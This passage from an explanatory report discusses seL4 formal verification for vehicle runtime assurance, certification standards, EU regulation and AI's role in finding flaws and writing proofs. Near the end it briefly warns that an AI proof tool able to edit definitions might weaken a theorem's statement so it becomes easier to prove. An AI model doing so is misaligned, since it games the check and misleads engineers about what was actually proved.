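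PROVERS has also helped with drivers. The software company Galois used CN, a tool that matured during the program, to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. The engineers had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from a data sheet, so a mistake in the sheet could carry over into the proof.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began studying seL4 in 2016 and has since worked with industry on products that use it. It also helped fund the 64-bit Arm security proofs that Proofcraft finished in August. The proofs are public, so every user benefits from them.

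Commercial use is harder to measure. Kry10 sells an operating system built on seL4 and has written a manual for developing safety-critical products with it. The manual's example resembles runtime assurance, with one function running a machine and a protected function stopping it if a person comes too near. ABB, which makes control systems for power grids and railways, has evaluated seL4 for combining protection functions with less critical software. The Chinese carmaker NIO presented its SkyOS vehicle software at the summit, though it is unclear from the abstract which parts use seL4. By comparison, QNX is in over 275 million cars, according to another summit talk.

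No fielded military runtime assurance system is publicly known to run on a formally verified kernel. Auto GCAS is in service, but its public descriptions do not mention such a kernel. RapidEdge is probably the nearest candidate, but it was still integrating seL4. Military programmes often keep their software secret, so an undisclosed system could exist.

### What certifiers and buyers require

ASTM F3269-21 requires the trusted components to meet the assurance level set for the untrusted controller's function, which may be the strictest level. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for software on civil aircraft, software that enforces partitions must also meet the level of the most critical partition. A designer who runs the monitor on the seL4 kernel therefore needs evidence that the kernel meets that level.

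DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how formal methods such as mathematical proof can satisfy some of DO-178C's objectives. But DO-178C also requires plans, reviews and a trace from each requirement to the code and the tests, and a proof does not produce these documents.

DO-326A, an airworthiness security process published in 2014 by the US standards organisation RTCA, covers deliberate attacks. An applicant for certification identifies how unauthorised electronic interference could endanger the aircraft, assesses the risk and shows that the protections work. The standard does not require a verified kernel. For a runtime assurance system, the applicant would have to explain how the design resists corruption, bypass, starvation, deception and recapture. The failure rates in a conventional safety analysis do not cover these threats.

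Military buyers add their own rules. Rockwell Collins says US defence systems must comply with CNSSI-1253, which sets security controls for national security systems. Programmes usually also need an authority to operate, which is an official's written acceptance of a system's cyber risk. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* says its tools can generate evidence for this approval and for airworthiness directly from existing source code. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for the main trial, partly because the technical barriers were low.

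US audits suggest that these requirements often came late or went untested. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that three of the five weapon programmes it examined had contracts with no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them. The Pentagon's testing office warned that year that exercises seldom let troops experience realistic cyberattacks, which it said resulted in "a false sense of confidence" (quoted in Collins Aerospace, 2024). Both reports are now five years old. The HACMS assessments, in which attackers had the source code and full control of one partition, are a good model for the missing tests.

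Regulators have been slow to require proofs. A panel at the seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which companies will not invest in the technology without a market, the market will not grow unless authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require it until it matures.

EU regulation may be starting to break the deadlock. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, applies fully from December 2027. Manufacturers who follow its official standards will be presumed to comply. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification of correctness, integrity and confidentiality to the draft standard for operating systems, and the drafters accepted all three. Without these additions, she argues, developers of a verified kernel would have had to supplement their proofs with weaker evidence, such as a scan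 for memory errors. The Act does not cover products made solely for defence, so its effect on military vehicles would be indirect.

### AI as attacker and proof writer

AI has made flaws in ordinary software easier to find. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, told the summit that AI code analysis went from producing "annoying AI-slop in early 2025 to unearthing critical vulnerabilities in early 2026".

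Faster searching with AI weakens old test results for unproved code. A Red Team that takes a year on average to find a flaw has an 89% chance of missing it in six weeks. If AI let the team search ten times as fast, that chance would fall to e^(−60/52), or about 32%. Defenders can use the same tools, but a vehicle's software is often hard to patch because each change may need new approval. On a converted helicopter like the Little Bird, the exposed code would include the Linux guests, the drivers and the commercial operating system on the flight computer. A search at any speed should still find no memory errors in seL4's proved C code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

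AI is also reducing the work of writing proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 OSDI paper, describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. A language model proposes proof steps, and conventional tools repair rejected steps, discard unpromising ones and finish small goals when the search stalls.

The benchmark supplies each theorem's statement, which saves the system some of the hardest work. The seL4 team spent much of its effort working out which invariants it needed. The system also left more than a fifth of the theorems unproved, and these may account for much more than a fifth of the human effort. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who apply language models to seL4's proofs, still describe the human effort of theorem proving as "prohibitively high" for industrial projects.

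Larger proofs are possible, however. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes how language models wrote long proofs in Isabelle, the program that checks seL4's proofs. The model first writes an outline with a placeholder for every difficult step. Automatic tools then fill in as many gaps as they can, and the model splits the remaining ones into smaller steps. The results include several standard theorems of topology, and over 90% of the material was not already in Isabelle's library. Long build times were a problem, as they had been for Boeing, and the model sometimes persisted with an approach that made the search grow out of control.

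Engineers can accept such a proof without trusting the AI, because Isabelle rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them. But an AI tool that can edit the definitions as well as the proofs might make a theorem easier to prove by weakening what it states. An engineer who asks for proof that a monitor approves only recoverable commands should therefore personally write or review the definition of "recoverable".

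AI agents are also beginning to build systems on seL4. The INSPECTA team is developing agents that write models, contracts, component code and tests for a toolset called HAMR. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University, who leads HAMR's development, says the workflow specifies where people must step in to define properties, check them and audit the results. David Hardin of Collins told the seL4 Summit that, with the help of AI agents, the barriers to using formal methods "are falling fast". If he is right, repairing a proof after a kernel change could become much cheaper, and vehicle makers would have less reason to fly a modified kernel without a proof.
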